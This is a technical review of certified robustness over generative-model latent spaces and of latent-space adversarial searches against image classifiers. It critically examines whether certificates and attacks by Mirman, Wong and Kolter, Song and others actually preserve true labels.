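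Published certificates cover sets of latent codes with several shapes. Mirman and colleagues use the line segment between the codes of two images. Wong and Kolter use a ball of codes that describe changes to one image. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of ball but a different proof method. *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) varies chosen latent coordinates and holds the others fixed. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) moves the code in one direction, calculated for each image.

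| Set of codes | What the proof establishes | Size of the set | Reason to expect one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment between two images | A detector gives one answer on the whole segment, or on a share of it that lies between two proven bounds | Fixed by the two images | Both end images have the same attribute |
| Ball of changes, proof by voting | A majority vote over noisy codes keeps the correct label, with 99.9% confidence | Large enough to hold the codes of all held-out changed images | Each training pair shows one object before and after a change |
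| Ball of changes, exact proof | The classifier itself returns the correct label on the whole ball | Three small radii, or the largest that the prover can manage | The same training pairs |
| Interval on chosen coordinates | The classifier returns the starting label on the whole interval | Several widths, up to the point where images stop looking real | The generator knows the class, or the class coordinate stays fixed |
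| Segment in one direction | The classifier keeps the answer it gave at the start | A tolerance that the user picks | The direction changes only one property |

### A segment between two images

The turning-head certificate of Mirman and colleagues covers the straight line from the code e₁ of a photograph to the code e₂ of its mirror image:

e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁), for every α from 0 to 1

The deterministic form proves that a detector's answer for a given attribute is the same at every α. The detector is a network that answers yes or no for each of 40 attributes, such as "bald" or "young". The probabilistic form is useful when the answer varies with α. It proves lower and upper bounds, l and u, on the probability that the detector gives the reference answer at a random α. The reference is usually the detector's own answer at e₁.

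Both forms follow the segment through the layers of the two networks. A ReLU layer, which replaces negative values with zero, bends the segment into a chain of shorter ones, each weighted by its share of the original. The chain soon has too many pieces to store, so the program encloses runs of short neighbouring pieces in boxes and gives each box their combined weight. At the output, l is the total weight of the boxes and segments that lie wholly on the correct side, and u is the total weight of those that touch it. In a worked example, a box of weight 0.6 lies wholly on the correct side and a segment of weight 0.4 crosses to the wrong side, so l is 0.6. Larger boxes make the bounds looser but still valid. On 100 pairs of celebrity photographs, using two networks with nearly 100,000 neurons in total, l and u differed by less than 0.002 on average.

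Mirman and his co-authors expected all 40 attributes to stay the same when the head turned, because none of them describes pose, and they proved this for at least 32. In another test, they added a moustache to a face by moving its code in a direction calculated from 80,000 training images. They proved that 30 attributes stayed the same, but for "No beard" the detector gave its original answer on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the segment.

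The paper acknowledges that the interpretation of that last result depends on which network one trusts. If the generator is reliable, the detector fails on about 16.5% of the segment. If the detector is reliable, the generator has changed an attribute that it should have preserved. If neither is reliable, the proof measures only how well they agree. Both may also be right, because some people would say that a man with a moustache no longer has "no beard". The bounds are extremely tight, but they apply only to the detector's output, not to whether the face has a beard.

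The codes on a segment may not all share a label, even if its two ends do. Yuan and colleagues object that the images between two faces with different orientations may also change gender, and that the images between a picture and a copy of it rotated by 30° may include one rotated by 90°. Certifying a segment also gives no guarantee for codes slightly to one side of it.

### A ball of changes learned from pairs

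Wong and Kolter start from pairs of images, each consisting of an original x and a changed version x̃, such as the same photograph with and without fog. Their generator is the decoder of a conditional VAE and receives x as well as the code, so the code has to describe only the change. The set is a ball in standardised coordinates u:

z = μ(x) + u·σ(x), with ‖u‖₂ ≤ η

Networks predict the centre μ(x) and the scale σ(x) from the original image alone.

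"Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning" proposes two criteria for a good set of latent codes. The "necessary subset" property is coverage of real pairs, meaning that for each original image and its real changed version, some code in the ball should decode to something close to the changed version. The "sufficient likelihood" property is that a random code from the ball should be fairly likely to produce the real changed image, which matters when the generator is used to make extra training data. The paper proves that a conditional VAE satisfies both criteria if it is trained well enough.

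To show coverage, suppose the average squared reconstruction error over the encoder's codes for a pair is at most c, and take a ball that contains the encoder's code with probability 1 − α. If every code in the ball had an error above c/(1 − α), the average would exceed c, so at least one code in the ball has an error of c/(1 − α) or less. The KL penalty keeps the encoder's codes near the prior, so a somewhat larger ball around μ(x) also contains this code. The theorem guarantees that such a code exists but doesn't limit the error of the other codes in the ball.

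The rule for the radius has the same purpose. Wong and Kolter encode held-out pairs and set

η = max ‖(μ(x, x̃) − μ(x)) / σ(x)‖₂

where μ(x, x̃) is the encoder's mean code for the pair and the maximum runs over all pairs. One unusual pair can therefore set the radius for every image. On CIFAR-10 with twelve kinds of corruption, the rule gave a radius of 28, although three quarters of the corrupted images had codes within 10.2. Even with only ten coordinates, the larger ball would have about 24,000 times the volume of the smaller one.

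Wong and Kolter accept that the ball may capture changes that were not in the data, which "can be both beneficial and unwanted". They argue that for adversarial attacks a set that is too large is generally better than one that is too small. This makes sense for someone looking for weaknesses, because they can discard a bad image after seeing it. But nobody sees the individual images when certifying a set, so the bad ones stay in.

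They also report the over-approximation error, the largest distance between the real changed image x̃ and any image from the ball. Training doesn't control this error. Their counterexample is a function with a spike of height a over an interval of width 2/a². As a grows, the function's average over normally distributed codes falls to zero while its peak grows without limit. Likewise, a generator can have a very good training score and still produce quite different images at a few codes. In their measurements on rotated, shifted and rescaled digits, the best code in the ball had an error of 0.11 and the worst they found had an error of 1.03.

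But a large over-approximation error isn't evidence of a class change. A digit rotated 45° to the left differs in many pixels from the same digit rotated 45° to the right, and both belong in the set. A small error doesn't rule out a class change either, because a single short stroke can turn an 8 into a 9. Neither the two criteria nor this error takes the true label of a generated image into account.

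The certificates cover only part of the set. Wong and Kolter certify by majority vote over 10,000 noisy codes, with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 10,000 votes agree, the lower bound on the true probability of the winning class is only about 0.9993, which limits the certified radius to about 3.2 times the noise level σ. Their largest noise level was 3.19, so no certificate could go beyond about 10.2, far short of 28. At that noise level, 39.4% of test images were certified with the correct label at radius 3.9, and none were at 10.2.

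Wu and colleagues replace the vote with a proof about the classifier itself. The difficulty is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that most image generators use in the last layer to map numbers into the range of pixel values. They enclose the curve between two straight lines and try to prove the statement for this looser version. Whenever the prover returns a counterexample that doesn't lie on the real curve, they add a bound with one bend that excludes it and try again. They stop when the proof succeeds, the prover finds a code that really changes the classifier's answer, or time runs out.

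For each kind of change, they trained a separate conditional VAE and took the first 100 test images that the classifier got right. The table gives the number of these images that were certified, with a limit of 20 minutes per image.

| Change | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, digits | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Rotation, digits | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Shear, digits | 76 | 4 | 0 |
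| Fog, CIFAR-10 | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Blur, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 99 | 94 |

Changing an image's brightness almost never changes which digit it shows, but rotating or shearing it enough can. An image may lack a certificate because the classifier fails, the prover ran out of time, or the digit really changed, and the counts don't separate these cases. A radius of 0.1 also isn't comparable across rows, because the scale σ(x) depends on the image and the generator.

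These balls are also small. With only two coordinates, a round ball of radius 0.5 holds about 12% of the prior's probability, and a ball of radius 0.1 holds about 0.5%. Small balls are less likely to contain a class change, but they may miss most of the fog or rotation that the generator learned. A certificate at radius 0.1 is better described as covering slight fog than fog in general.

Wu and his co-authors acknowledge the dependence on the generator and recommend examining each counterexample to decide whether the classifier or the generator failed. This helps when a proof fails, but a successful proof has no counterexample to examine, so a change of class that the classifier misses goes unnoticed. They also suggest that people validate the changes the generator has learned, which could catch this error.

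### Changing one property at a time

A narrower set is another way to keep the class fixed. Bharadhwaj and colleagues cover an interval on a chosen coordinate:

|z_i − z⁰_i| ≤ η, with all other coordinates equal to those of the starting code z⁰

For a classifier that detects eyeglasses on faces, the designer varies the latent coordinates for pose or smile and keeps those for eyeglasses fixed. For one that detects vegetation in photographs of towers, the designer varies the clouds or the brightness. Fixing the part of the code that carries the class is meant to preserve the label, but it works only as well as the generator separates the properties. If moving the pose coordinate also removes the glasses from some faces, the interval contains a change of class.

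Unlike the others, their certificate runs from the latent code to the answer without passing through an image, because the classifier shares an encoder with the generator and reads the code directly. The prover starts with a range of values for the chosen coordinate, computes a range for every number in the next layer, and continues to the output. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible score for the starting label is above the highest possible score for any other. Skipping the image keeps the ranges much narrower. But the true label belongs to an image, so one still needs the generator to see what the codes in the interval show. If a generated image is fed back to the classifier, the encoder may also give it a slightly different code from the one in the proof.

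Bharadhwaj and colleagues report verified error, the share of test images for which the proof fails. For the eyeglasses classifier under changes of pose, it was 1% at an interval width of 0.5, 20% at 1.0 and 48% at 2.0. These figures are upper limits on the classifier's errors measured against the starting label. The ranges used in the proof include combinations of values that never occur together, so the proof can fail even when the classifier is constant on the interval.

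Yuan and colleagues don't need a generator whose coordinates already have separate meanings. They calculate the directions from the Jacobian J(z), the table of how strongly each pixel responds to each coordinate near z. They split JᵀJ into a simpler matrix that holds the main effects and a remainder that they treat as noise. A standard decomposition of the simpler matrix then gives perpendicular directions, some of which change the image while the rest leave it almost unchanged. The certificate covers the segment

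z + t·v, for every t from 0 to the chosen tolerance

where v is one of the directions that change the image. On high-resolution photographs of faces there were around 35 of them.

The latent space needs two properties, independence and continuity. Independence means that moving in one direction changes only one attribute of the image. Continuity means that the image changes gradually as the code moves. An extra training term enforces continuity by pulling the image of a code on the segment between two others towards the images at the two ends. The segment should then contain every intermediate image and no others.

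A continuous change can still alter the label, since an 8 can turn into a 9 as gradually as one likes. Independence preserves the label only if the class is among the properties that stay fixed. Perpendicular directions may not ensure this, because they only keep one latent coordinate fixed while another moves, and a property such as gender may depend on both. The Jacobian also describes very small moves around z, while the segment has a finite length.

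Yuan and his co-authors argue that the changes are not arbitrary, because the generator learns from real images and so will not turn an eye into a nose. This is a reason to expect realistic images, but not to expect the class to stay the same, since the training data for digits contain plenty of both 8s and 9s.

They checked the results where a formula gives the answer. For shifts, rotations, changes of size and shears, they drew the smallest rectangle around the object and measured its geometry. In 10,000 checks, no image from the segment exceeded the geometric difference between its two ends, so a segment that ends at a 30° rotation should not contain a 90° one. For weather, artistic style and facial changes, they say a ground truth is difficult to obtain, and they offer example images. Their certificate takes the classifier's own answer on the starting image as the reference, so it can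 succeed even when that answer is wrong.

Their method for local edits comes closer to preserving labels. It finds the directions that change a chosen region, such as the eyes, and projects them onto the directions that leave the rest of the image unchanged. If the class depends only on the rest of the image, the edit can't change the class. This suits a face-recognition network that should ignore whether the eyes are open, but it doesn't help much with a handwritten digit, where changing almost any part of the stroke may change the class.

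### Telling the generator the class

An unconditional generator has codes for all classes in one space, so only the size and position of the set keep it from reaching another class. The designer therefore needs to know how far away the nearest class change is. The autoencoders of Mirman and colleagues have a single space for all classes, and their certificates depend on a good choice of end images.

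With a class-conditional generator G(z, y), the certificate fixes the label y and varies only z, so every code in the ball is paired with the same label. The ball can then be much larger, although the generator may still produce an image of the wrong class. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use generators with class-conditional latent spaces for ImageNet and for chest X-rays. They tested the X-ray generator by generating 1,000 images at each of four ball widths and giving them to an existing pneumonia classifier trained on real patients' X-rays.

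| Width | Outside classifier's accuracy on generated X-rays | Verified error for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 2% |
| 1.0 | 84% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 81% | 24% |
| 2.0 | 75% | 43% |

They call these images "highly reliable", which is too strong for the last row. The outside classifier also makes mistakes, so one can't conclude that a quarter of the images at width 2.0 show the wrong condition. But its accuracy falls by ten points as the width grows, most likely because more images have the wrong label or look unlike real X-rays. At width 2.0, 57% of test images still had a certificate for their starting label.

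Their upper limit for the width came from a different test, in which people tried to tell generated X-rays from real ones. This test rules out images that look fake, but a realistic X-ray of a healthy lung would pass even if the generator was supposed to produce an X-ray showing pneumonia.

Certificates for two classes can be checked against each other without human labels. Suppose we try to certify that a classifier answers 8 on every image generated from a ball of codes with the label 8, and 9 on every image generated from a ball of codes with the label 9. The classifier gives each image only one answer, so if both balls produce the same image of an ambiguous digit, at least one of the proofs must fail. Such a failure can reveal that the balls are too large, but two successful proofs don't show that the images from the first ball are 8s.

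The conditional VAEs of Wong and Kolter and of Wu and colleagues are conditioned on an image instead of a class. The generated image keeps the label of the input image, provided the changes in the training pairs preserve labels. Rotating digits by up to 45° is fairly safe, but training pairs with 180° rotations would teach the generator to turn a 6 into a 9, and the generator would score better on the coverage criteria for doing so. Whoever collects the pairs therefore decides which changes count as harmless.

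### From single images to the whole generated distribution

All these sets are defined around a particular starting image. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019, *Verification of Neural Networks*) proposed instead to define robustness over the images that a generative model produces, so that the claim doesn't depend on a finite list of test images. One still has to say which label is correct for each code. A classifier that returned the same label for every output of an unconditional generator would be useless, so the natural claim is that the label stays constant around most codes. The cap from the previous section then applies. With a class-conditional generator, one can ask how often the classifier returns the requested label for a random code, which again assumes that the generator produced an image of the requested class.

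Bharadhwaj and colleagues use a simpler method to make a general claim. For a given latent coordinate, they average the certified intervals of all training images, widen the result by one standard deviation at each end and publish it as a range. A user encodes a new image and checks whether its coordinate falls inside that range. This is a practical rule of thumb, but falling inside the range doesn't certify the new image. At a verified error of 20%, one test image in five has no certificate, though its coordinate may well fall inside the range.

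The two 2026 certificates described earlier, the noisy vote of Zhang and colleagues and the vehicle benchmark, also don't compare generated images with labels from people or from a known rule.

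## Searching a latent space for misclassified images

A latent-ball certificate is false if any code in the ball generates an image that changes the classifier's answer. Searching for such a code usually takes much less computation than proving that none exists, and a successful search produces an image that people can look at. Some searches start from a real image and explore the codes near its own, while others start from a random code and a requested class. In both cases the true labels of the generated images are unknown, so researchers need some other reason to believe that the class was kept.

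### Encoding a real image and moving its code

Stutz and colleagues start from a test image x that the classifier f correctly labels y. They use the VAE-GAN trained only on class y, whose codes have ten coordinates, and search for

max L(f(G(z + ζ)), y) over all ζ with ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ 0.3

Here L is the classifier's training loss, which is high when f gives the label y a low probability. The search runs as follows.

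1. The encoder for class y turns x into a code z.
2. The program picks a random offset ζ inside the box, so that no coordinate differs from z by more than 0.3.
3. The decoder for class y turns z + ζ into an image, and f classifies it.
4. Because the decoder and the classifier are both differentiable, the program can compute how the loss responds to each of the ten coordinates. It moves ζ a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
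5. If a coordinate of ζ leaves the box, the program moves it back to the edge. It also keeps every coordinate of z + ζ between −2 and 2, where the VAE-GAN saw most of its codes in training.
6. The search stops when f no longer answers y, or after 40 steps. The program tries up to five random starting offsets.

Each step moves a coordinate by about 0.005, so one run can move it at most about 0.2 within a box 0.6 wide. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that f is constant on the box. Checking f on G(z) before the search also helps, because the decoder reproduces x imperfectly. If f already misclassifies G(z), the error comes from the encoding, not the search.

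The formula does not refer to the true label. Stutz and colleagues rely on the decoder, which learned only from images of class y, to keep the images in that class, and they report no human labels for the images they found. In a supplementary experiment, they replaced the separate VAE-GANs with a single one for all classes and cut the limit from 0.3 to 0.1, which shrinks the box's volume about 59,000-fold. Some of the images still crossed into another class, so the smaller limit did not make up for the missing class information, at least in that generator.

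Separate decoders can also fail, and Stutz and colleagues warn that the images these decoders generate are not always on the true manifold. This is more likely to matter in a search than with randomly generated images, because the search looks for images that f misclassifies, and f is very likely to misclassify a malformed letter.

Stutz and colleagues also trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images and attacked each one. The search succeeded less often as the classifiers' ordinary test error fell. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary test errors found by a search. The link was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, where they say the images from their VAE-GANs were not close enough to real errors.

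### Ordinary attacks leave the manifold almost at right angles

The FONTS test described earlier showed that ordinary attacks change an image almost perpendicularly to the manifold. Stutz and colleagues repeated the test on EMNIST, a large set of scanned handwritten characters whose manifold is unknown. For each adversarial example, they approximated the manifold with a flat 50-dimensional space that contains the original image and extends in the directions of the adversarial example's 50 nearest neighbours among real images. For ordinary attacks, the distance from the adversarial example to this space was almost the full length of the pixel change, so the change was almost perpendicular to the approximate manifold. Images from the latent search lay clearly closer to this space.

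They explain this with a short argument about gradients. Suppose that training has made the loss g nearly constant on the manifold around x, because the classifier is right about all the images there. For a nearby image x′ on the manifold,

0 = g(x′) − g(x) = ⟨∇g, x′ − x⟩

with the gradient ∇g taken at some point between x and x′. As x′ approaches x, the difference x′ − x becomes a direction along the manifold, so the gradient at x must be perpendicular to every such direction. An attack that follows the gradient to raise the loss as fast as possible will therefore step straight off the manifold.

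The EMNIST measurement is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because almost any direction in pixel space would pass the test. A 50-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space captures on average 50/784, or 6.4%, of a random vector's squared length, so the part of the vector outside the subspace has about 97% of the full length. The measurement therefore shows that ordinary attacks have no particular tendency to follow the manifold, but it doesn't distinguish attacks that move away from the manifold from attacks whose direction is unrelated to it.

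The argument's assumption that the loss is constant on the manifold can't be exactly true either, because then there would be no on-manifold adversarial examples. Stutz and colleagues found some, though they describe them as significantly harder to obtain than ordinary ones. A latent search succeeds where the classifier's loss still varies along the manifold. An ordinary attack rarely reaches those places because a step perpendicular to the manifold is easier. A classifier's resistance to pixel attacks is therefore weak evidence of how it will do against a latent search.

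### Searching by sampling

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, had already searched latent codes without gradients. They trained a GAN with 64-coordinate codes on handwritten digits. A GAN has no encoder, so they added an inverter, a network that estimates the code of an image. They trained the inverter both to give a real image a code from which the generator could rebuild it and to recover the code the generator had used to make an image.

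To attack an image, the program draws 5,000 codes close to the image's code, decodes them into images and runs the classifier on them. If every label matches the original, it widens the range by 0.01 and draws again. Once some labels change, it keeps the code closest to the starting point among those whose label changed. A faster version starts with a wide range and repeatedly narrows it, and it gave similar results in about a quarter of the time.

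This method needs only the classifier's answers, so it also works on classifiers without gradients. Zhao and colleagues used it to attack a random forest, for example, which takes a vote among decision trees. But random samples in 64 dimensions rarely fall near the direction of the closest changed answer. Suppose the classifier changes its answer beyond a flat boundary at distance 1, and the samples are spread evenly over all directions. The first sample beyond the boundary will then typically appear when the search range has grown to about 2. The distance the search reports is a valid upper limit on the distance to the nearest changed answer, but it can be about twice the true distance. Gradient steps move directly toward the boundary, which is why Stutz and colleagues could use a small box and 40 steps.

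Zhao and colleagues used the distance to compare classifiers. Over 100 test digits, the average was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45% test accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet, a small convolutional network with 98.71% test accuracy. LeNet needed the larger change on 78% of the digits. The distance also rose with test accuracy among 80 networks of various sizes, and Zhao and colleagues propose using it to judge classifiers without labelled data.

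This ranking would fail for a classifier that is too invariant, because a classifier that never changed its answer would have an unlimited distance. The correlation held because the 80 networks differed only in size, regularisation and amount of training data, and none had been trained to keep its answer the same over a large ball.

A search against an accurate classifier can also cross the true class boundary. A perfect classifier changes its answer only when the true label changes, so every image found by a search against it has a new true label. Images found against LeNet are therefore more suspect than images found against the random forest. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assume small moves keep the class. Some of their images seemed to belong to another class, and they respond that the classifiers in those cases needed much larger changes. That helps with comparing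 classifiers, but it doesn't show whether a particular image was misclassified.

Their pilot study with people also left open whether the images still showed the original digit. For each of 20 digits, they made one adversarial image against the random forest and one against LeNet, and they collected 13 responses to each question. People judged 88% of the random forest images to look handwritten, compared with 71% of the LeNet images, and judged the random forest image closer to the original 87% of the time. Nobody was asked which digit the image showed, so an 8 that had become a convincing 9 would still have been judged handwritten.

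In one example from the same paper, the true class may well have changed. A classifier with 71.3% accuracy distinguished photographs of churches from photographs of towers. The search changed its answer from "church" to "tower" by sharpening roofs, narrowing buildings or turning a tree into a tower. These changes are natural for the domain, as Zhao and colleagues say, but "tower" may be the correct label for a photograph that has gained a tower.

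### Starting from a random code

Song and colleagues dispense with the real image. Their generator G(z, y) takes a label along with the code, and the attacker chooses two labels: the source, which people should see in the image, and the target, which the classifier should return. The program draws a random code z⁰ and then takes gradient steps on z to reduce

−log f(y_target | G(z, y_source))
+ λ₁ · (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0)
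− λ₂ · log c(y_source | G(z, y_source))

where m is the number of coordinates in the code.

The first line is small when the classifier is confident in the target label, so minimizing it moves the search toward images that the classifier assigns that label. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, so the program uses the most probable label other than the source label as the target.

The second line keeps z near its random starting point by penalizing any coordinate that moves more than ε. This limit is soft, unlike the hard box of Stutz and colleagues, so a search can exceed it if the gain outweighs the penalty. Song and colleagues include this line mainly to obtain varied images, since without it every search for a given class might end at the same image.

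In the third line, c is the auxiliary classifier trained alongside the generator. The line is small when c assigns a high probability to the source class, so c acts as a substitute for the true label. Song and colleagues hoped that c and the attacked classifier f would make largely unrelated mistakes, so that an image that fools only f would probably still show the source class.

They set λ₂ to zero on MNIST, which removes this check, and to 100 on SVHN (house numbers) and CelebA (faces). The MNIST results therefore test how reliably the generator produces the requested digit during an adversarial search, with no other safeguard for the label.

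If the classifier doesn't return the target label after a fixed number of steps, the program discards the attempt and starts again from a new z⁰ until it succeeds. It doesn't count the failures. With enough computing time, a classifier that erred near only one random code in a million could yield as many images as one that erred everywhere.

### What people saw in the images

Song and colleagues showed each image to five online workers, who chose one of the ten digits or "N/A", and counted the majority vote as the true label. When they tested this procedure on real MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the dataset's labels.

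They attacked two classifiers with certificates against pixel changes of up to 0.1, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and the other by Kolter and Wong. For each classifier, they made 1,000 images of each digit. The table gives the percentage of images that people labeled as the intended digit.

| Intended digit | Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang | Kolter and Wong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8 | 94.2 |
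| 1 | 48.3 | 57.3 |
| 2 | 86.7 | 92.2 |
| 3 | 93.7 | 94.0 |
| 4 | 94.7 | 93.7 |
| 5 | 85.7 | 89.6 |
| 6 | 93.4 | 95.7 |
| 7 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| 8 | 96.8 | 96.3 |
| 9 | 95.0 | 93.5 |
| All | 86.6 | 88.8 |

All of Song and colleagues' samples fool the second classifier, because the program keeps only images that the classifier labels as something other than the intended digit. They write that 88.8% of the samples fool it, but that figure is the share of these images in which people saw the intended digit.

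They compare the acceptance rates with the certified limits, under which a pixel attack of up to 0.1 can succeed on at most 35.0% of images for the first classifier and 5.8% for the second. The certified limits are shares of dataset images, while the acceptance rates are shares of images that already fool the classifier, so the gap between the 5.8% limit and the 88.8% acceptance rate doesn't measure how much stronger the new attack is. Song and colleagues point out that the attack doesn't break the certificates, because a generated digit need not lie within 0.1 of any certified one.

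The intended 1s are the exception, making up a tenth of the images but about 39% of the rejected ones for the first classifier and 38% for the second. Song and colleagues don't explain why. A likely reason is that a 1 is a single stroke with little room for variation. To change the classifier's label, the search may need to add a hook or a second stroke, which would also stop people from reading the image as a 1.

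The acceptance rates don't distinguish between the reasons an image was rejected. The majority may have seen another digit, either because the latent-space move changed the digit or because the generator drew the wrong one from the start. The majority may have chosen "N/A" because the image was illegible. The votes may also have split, for example two for 1, two for 7 and one for "N/A".

The classifier may also be wrong about a rejected image. Suppose the intended digit was 1, people saw a 7 and the classifier predicted 4. The image counts as a failed attack, although the classifier misclassified a legible digit. If people's votes are correct, the acceptance rate is therefore a lower bound on the share of found images that are unrestricted adversarial examples. Finding the rest would require comparing the classifier's prediction with the workers' votes as well as the intended label.

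Even the accepted images were not always clear, and all five workers agreed on only about half of the images, with some variation between datasets. In another test, workers saw a generated digit next to a real one and had to pick out the generated one, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right 76.8% of the time for digits aimed at the first certified classifier and 78.2% for the second. For ordinary pixel attacks strong enough to have similar success rates, they were right 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, so the generated digits looked more natural than the heavily altered ones.

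Song and colleagues also attacked adversarially trained classifiers, with 100 images for each pair of source and target classes. People accepted 85.2% of the images on MNIST, 84.2% on SVHN and 91.1% on CelebA, where the classes were male and female. They used the third line of the formula for SVHN and CelebA but not for MNIST. The similar acceptance rates suggest that this line made no large difference, though the datasets differ too much for a reliable comparison.

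Other classifiers also labeled the accepted MNIST images from this experiment. A network of the same design without adversarial training got 95.1% of them right, two networks of another design got 92.7% and 93.7%, and the certified classifiers got 77.1% and 84.3%. The independently trained networks thus mostly agreed with people, which is some evidence that the images show the intended digit and that the mistakes are mostly specific to the classifier under attack.

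That evidence doesn't extend to a variant in which the program also adds up to 0.3 of adjustable noise to each pixel. The other classifiers' accuracy on those images ranged from 63.0% to 84.9%. Tramèr and colleagues could sometimes change the digit that people saw with pixel changes of this size, so the noise brings back the problem that the generator was supposed to avoid. People still accepted 85.0% of the noisy images, almost the same share as without noise.

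### Whether the classifier or the generator is at fault

If the classifier f predicts a different label from the one requested from the generator, one of the two networks has usually made a mistake. Song and colleagues argue that the mistake is more likely to be the classifier's, based on how much a network's output can change when its input changes slightly.

They begin with a linear function that has m inputs and n outputs, given by a table of weights. They assume that the weights are mutually independent random numbers, none larger than K in size. If no input changes by more than ε, then with probability 1 − δ the average change in the outputs is at most

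εKm + 4εK · √(m(m log 2 + log(1/δ)) / n)

The limit grows with the number of inputs and shrinks with the number of outputs, so it is lower for a generator, which has few inputs and many outputs, than for a classifier, which has the reverse. With 10 code coordinates, 784 pixels, 10 classes and a probability of 95%, the limit is about 11εK for the generator and about 1,600εK for the classifier. Song and colleagues conclude that the generator should be much more stable. They extend this to real networks by treating them as linear over small distances, but say they have not rigorously proved this step.

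Of the assumptions, independence between the weights fails most clearly. In a trained generator, the weights linking one code coordinate to neighbouring pixels are strongly related, because one coordinate may thicken a whole stroke or close a loop. Coordinated changes like these can turn an 8 into a 9. If the weights were independent, changing the code would add static to the image instead of altering the digit.

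The comparison also relies on upper limits, and a higher limit for the classifier doesn't mean that its output actually moves more. The limits are comparable only if ε and K are the same size for both networks, but ε is a change in code for one and a change in pixel brightness for the other. The average pixel change is a poor guide to the class, since one short stroke can change the digit while leaving most pixels unchanged.

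A search keeps only the codes on which f disagrees with the requested label, so the generator could be more stable at a typical code and still cause many of the disagreements. Suppose that the generator draws the wrong digit for 1% of codes, that f is right about all of those images, and that f errs on 1% of the images that the generator drew correctly. If one tries random codes and keeps the disagreements, about half of them will be generator errors. If a better classifier errs on only 0.1% of correctly drawn images, the generator's share rises to 91%, because the classifier contributes fewer errors while the generator makes as many as before.

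A gradient search may find an even larger share of images whose true class has changed. The first line of Song and colleagues' formula rewards any code on which f is confident in the target label. If the generator can be made to draw a clean 9 when asked for an 8, a good classifier will be very confident that the image is a 9, so a search with 9 as its target will favor that code. The penalty for moving away from the starting point z⁰ helps only if the code for the wrong drawing lies far from it.

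People accepted most of the images, so the classifiers were at fault in most of the disagreements, as Song and colleagues expected. But the dimension argument can't be the reason, because the share of accepted images ranges from 48.3% to 96.8% across digits for the same pair of networks, whose input and output sizes don't change with the digit. Of the images intended as 1s and tested against the first classifier, people rejected more than they accepted.

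The prediction that a search against a better classifier finds a larger share of generator mistakes has mixed support. The pilot study by Zhao and colleagues fits it, since images found against the more accurate classifier looked less like handwriting. The two certified classifiers point slightly the other way, because the one with higher test accuracy (98.2% compared with 95.8%) also has the higher acceptance rate. But they were trained by different methods, and two classifiers are too few to separate the effect of accuracy from that of their other differences.

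### How later searches keep the label

In *AT-GAN*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) reran the search of Song and colleagues as a baseline. They note that passing an auxiliary classifier doesn't guarantee a realistic image, so the method needs human evaluation, but they report only how often each attack fools a classifier. For an MNIST classifier adversarially trained with a strong multi-step attack, they report a success rate of 84.6% for the search. Song and colleagues report 85.2% for a classifier with the same type of defence. These similar figures don't establish a successful replication, because Song and colleagues counted only images that people accepted after they had fooled the classifier, whereas Wang, He and colleagues counted all images that fooled it.

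Wang and colleagues' own method changes the generator instead of the code. They copy a trained class-conditional GAN and continue training the copy until its images fool the classifier. A second loss term pulls each image towards the one the original generator produces from the same code and label. The trained copy generates images without a search, making 1,000 in 0.2 seconds, compared with at least two and a half minutes for the earlier method. It fooled the same adversarially trained classifier 91.4% of the time.

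To support their claim that these images are as realistic as real ones, they prove that under ideal conditions the copy's images follow almost the same distribution as real images, class by class. Their results show that those conditions did not hold. An undefended classifier with an error rate of 0.9% on real digits mislabelled 98.7% of the copy's images. If the images and their labels had followed nearly the same distribution as the real ones, the error rate would have stayed near 0.9%. The copy must have produced unusual digits, digits of the wrong class, or both, and only human labels could show in what proportion.

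Some searches are meant to change the class. *xGEMs* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2018) moves an image's latent code until the classifier switches to a chosen label, then uses what changed in the image to explain the classifier and detect its biases.

More recent attacks can use large pretrained generators. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) uses the VAE from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The VAE was trained on a large and varied collection of images. It does not take an image's class as input, so it lacks the protection that Stutz and colleagues got from separate decoders. Shaar and colleagues limit pixel changes instead.

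The search begins with the code of a photograph from ImageNet and takes 150 gradient steps. At each step the program decodes the current code, resizes and crops the result in four random ways, and averages the loss of a classifier over the four versions. This favours changes that survive the usual preparation of images for a classifier. Every ten steps, the program also smooths the difference between the current code and the original one, which removes small artefacts. The quantity it reduces is

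−(average classifier loss) + 10 · (average over pixels of max(|x̃ᵢ − xᵢ| − 16/255, 0))

where x is the original photograph and x̃ is the decoded image. The second part is zero as long as no pixel has changed by more than 16/255, about 6% of its range.

Shaar and colleagues search the latent space mainly for changes that also fool classifiers other than the one they attack. Small moves in the latent code change the picture smoothly, and they argue that different networks are more likely to share a weakness to smooth changes than to fine noise. Using gradients from one convolutional network, ResNet-50, they made images that fooled nine networks, including ResNet-50, 89.9% of the time on average. The images fooled the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which has a very different design, 71.3% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the best earlier attack.

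A pixel limit, unlike class-conditional generation, protects the label without relying on how well the generator separates classes. A smooth 6% change in brightness or colour will leave most photographed objects recognisable. But the penalty also discourages many of the changes that latent searches were meant to explore. Tilting a digit or turning a head can keep the label, yet it changes many pixels by far more than 16/255.

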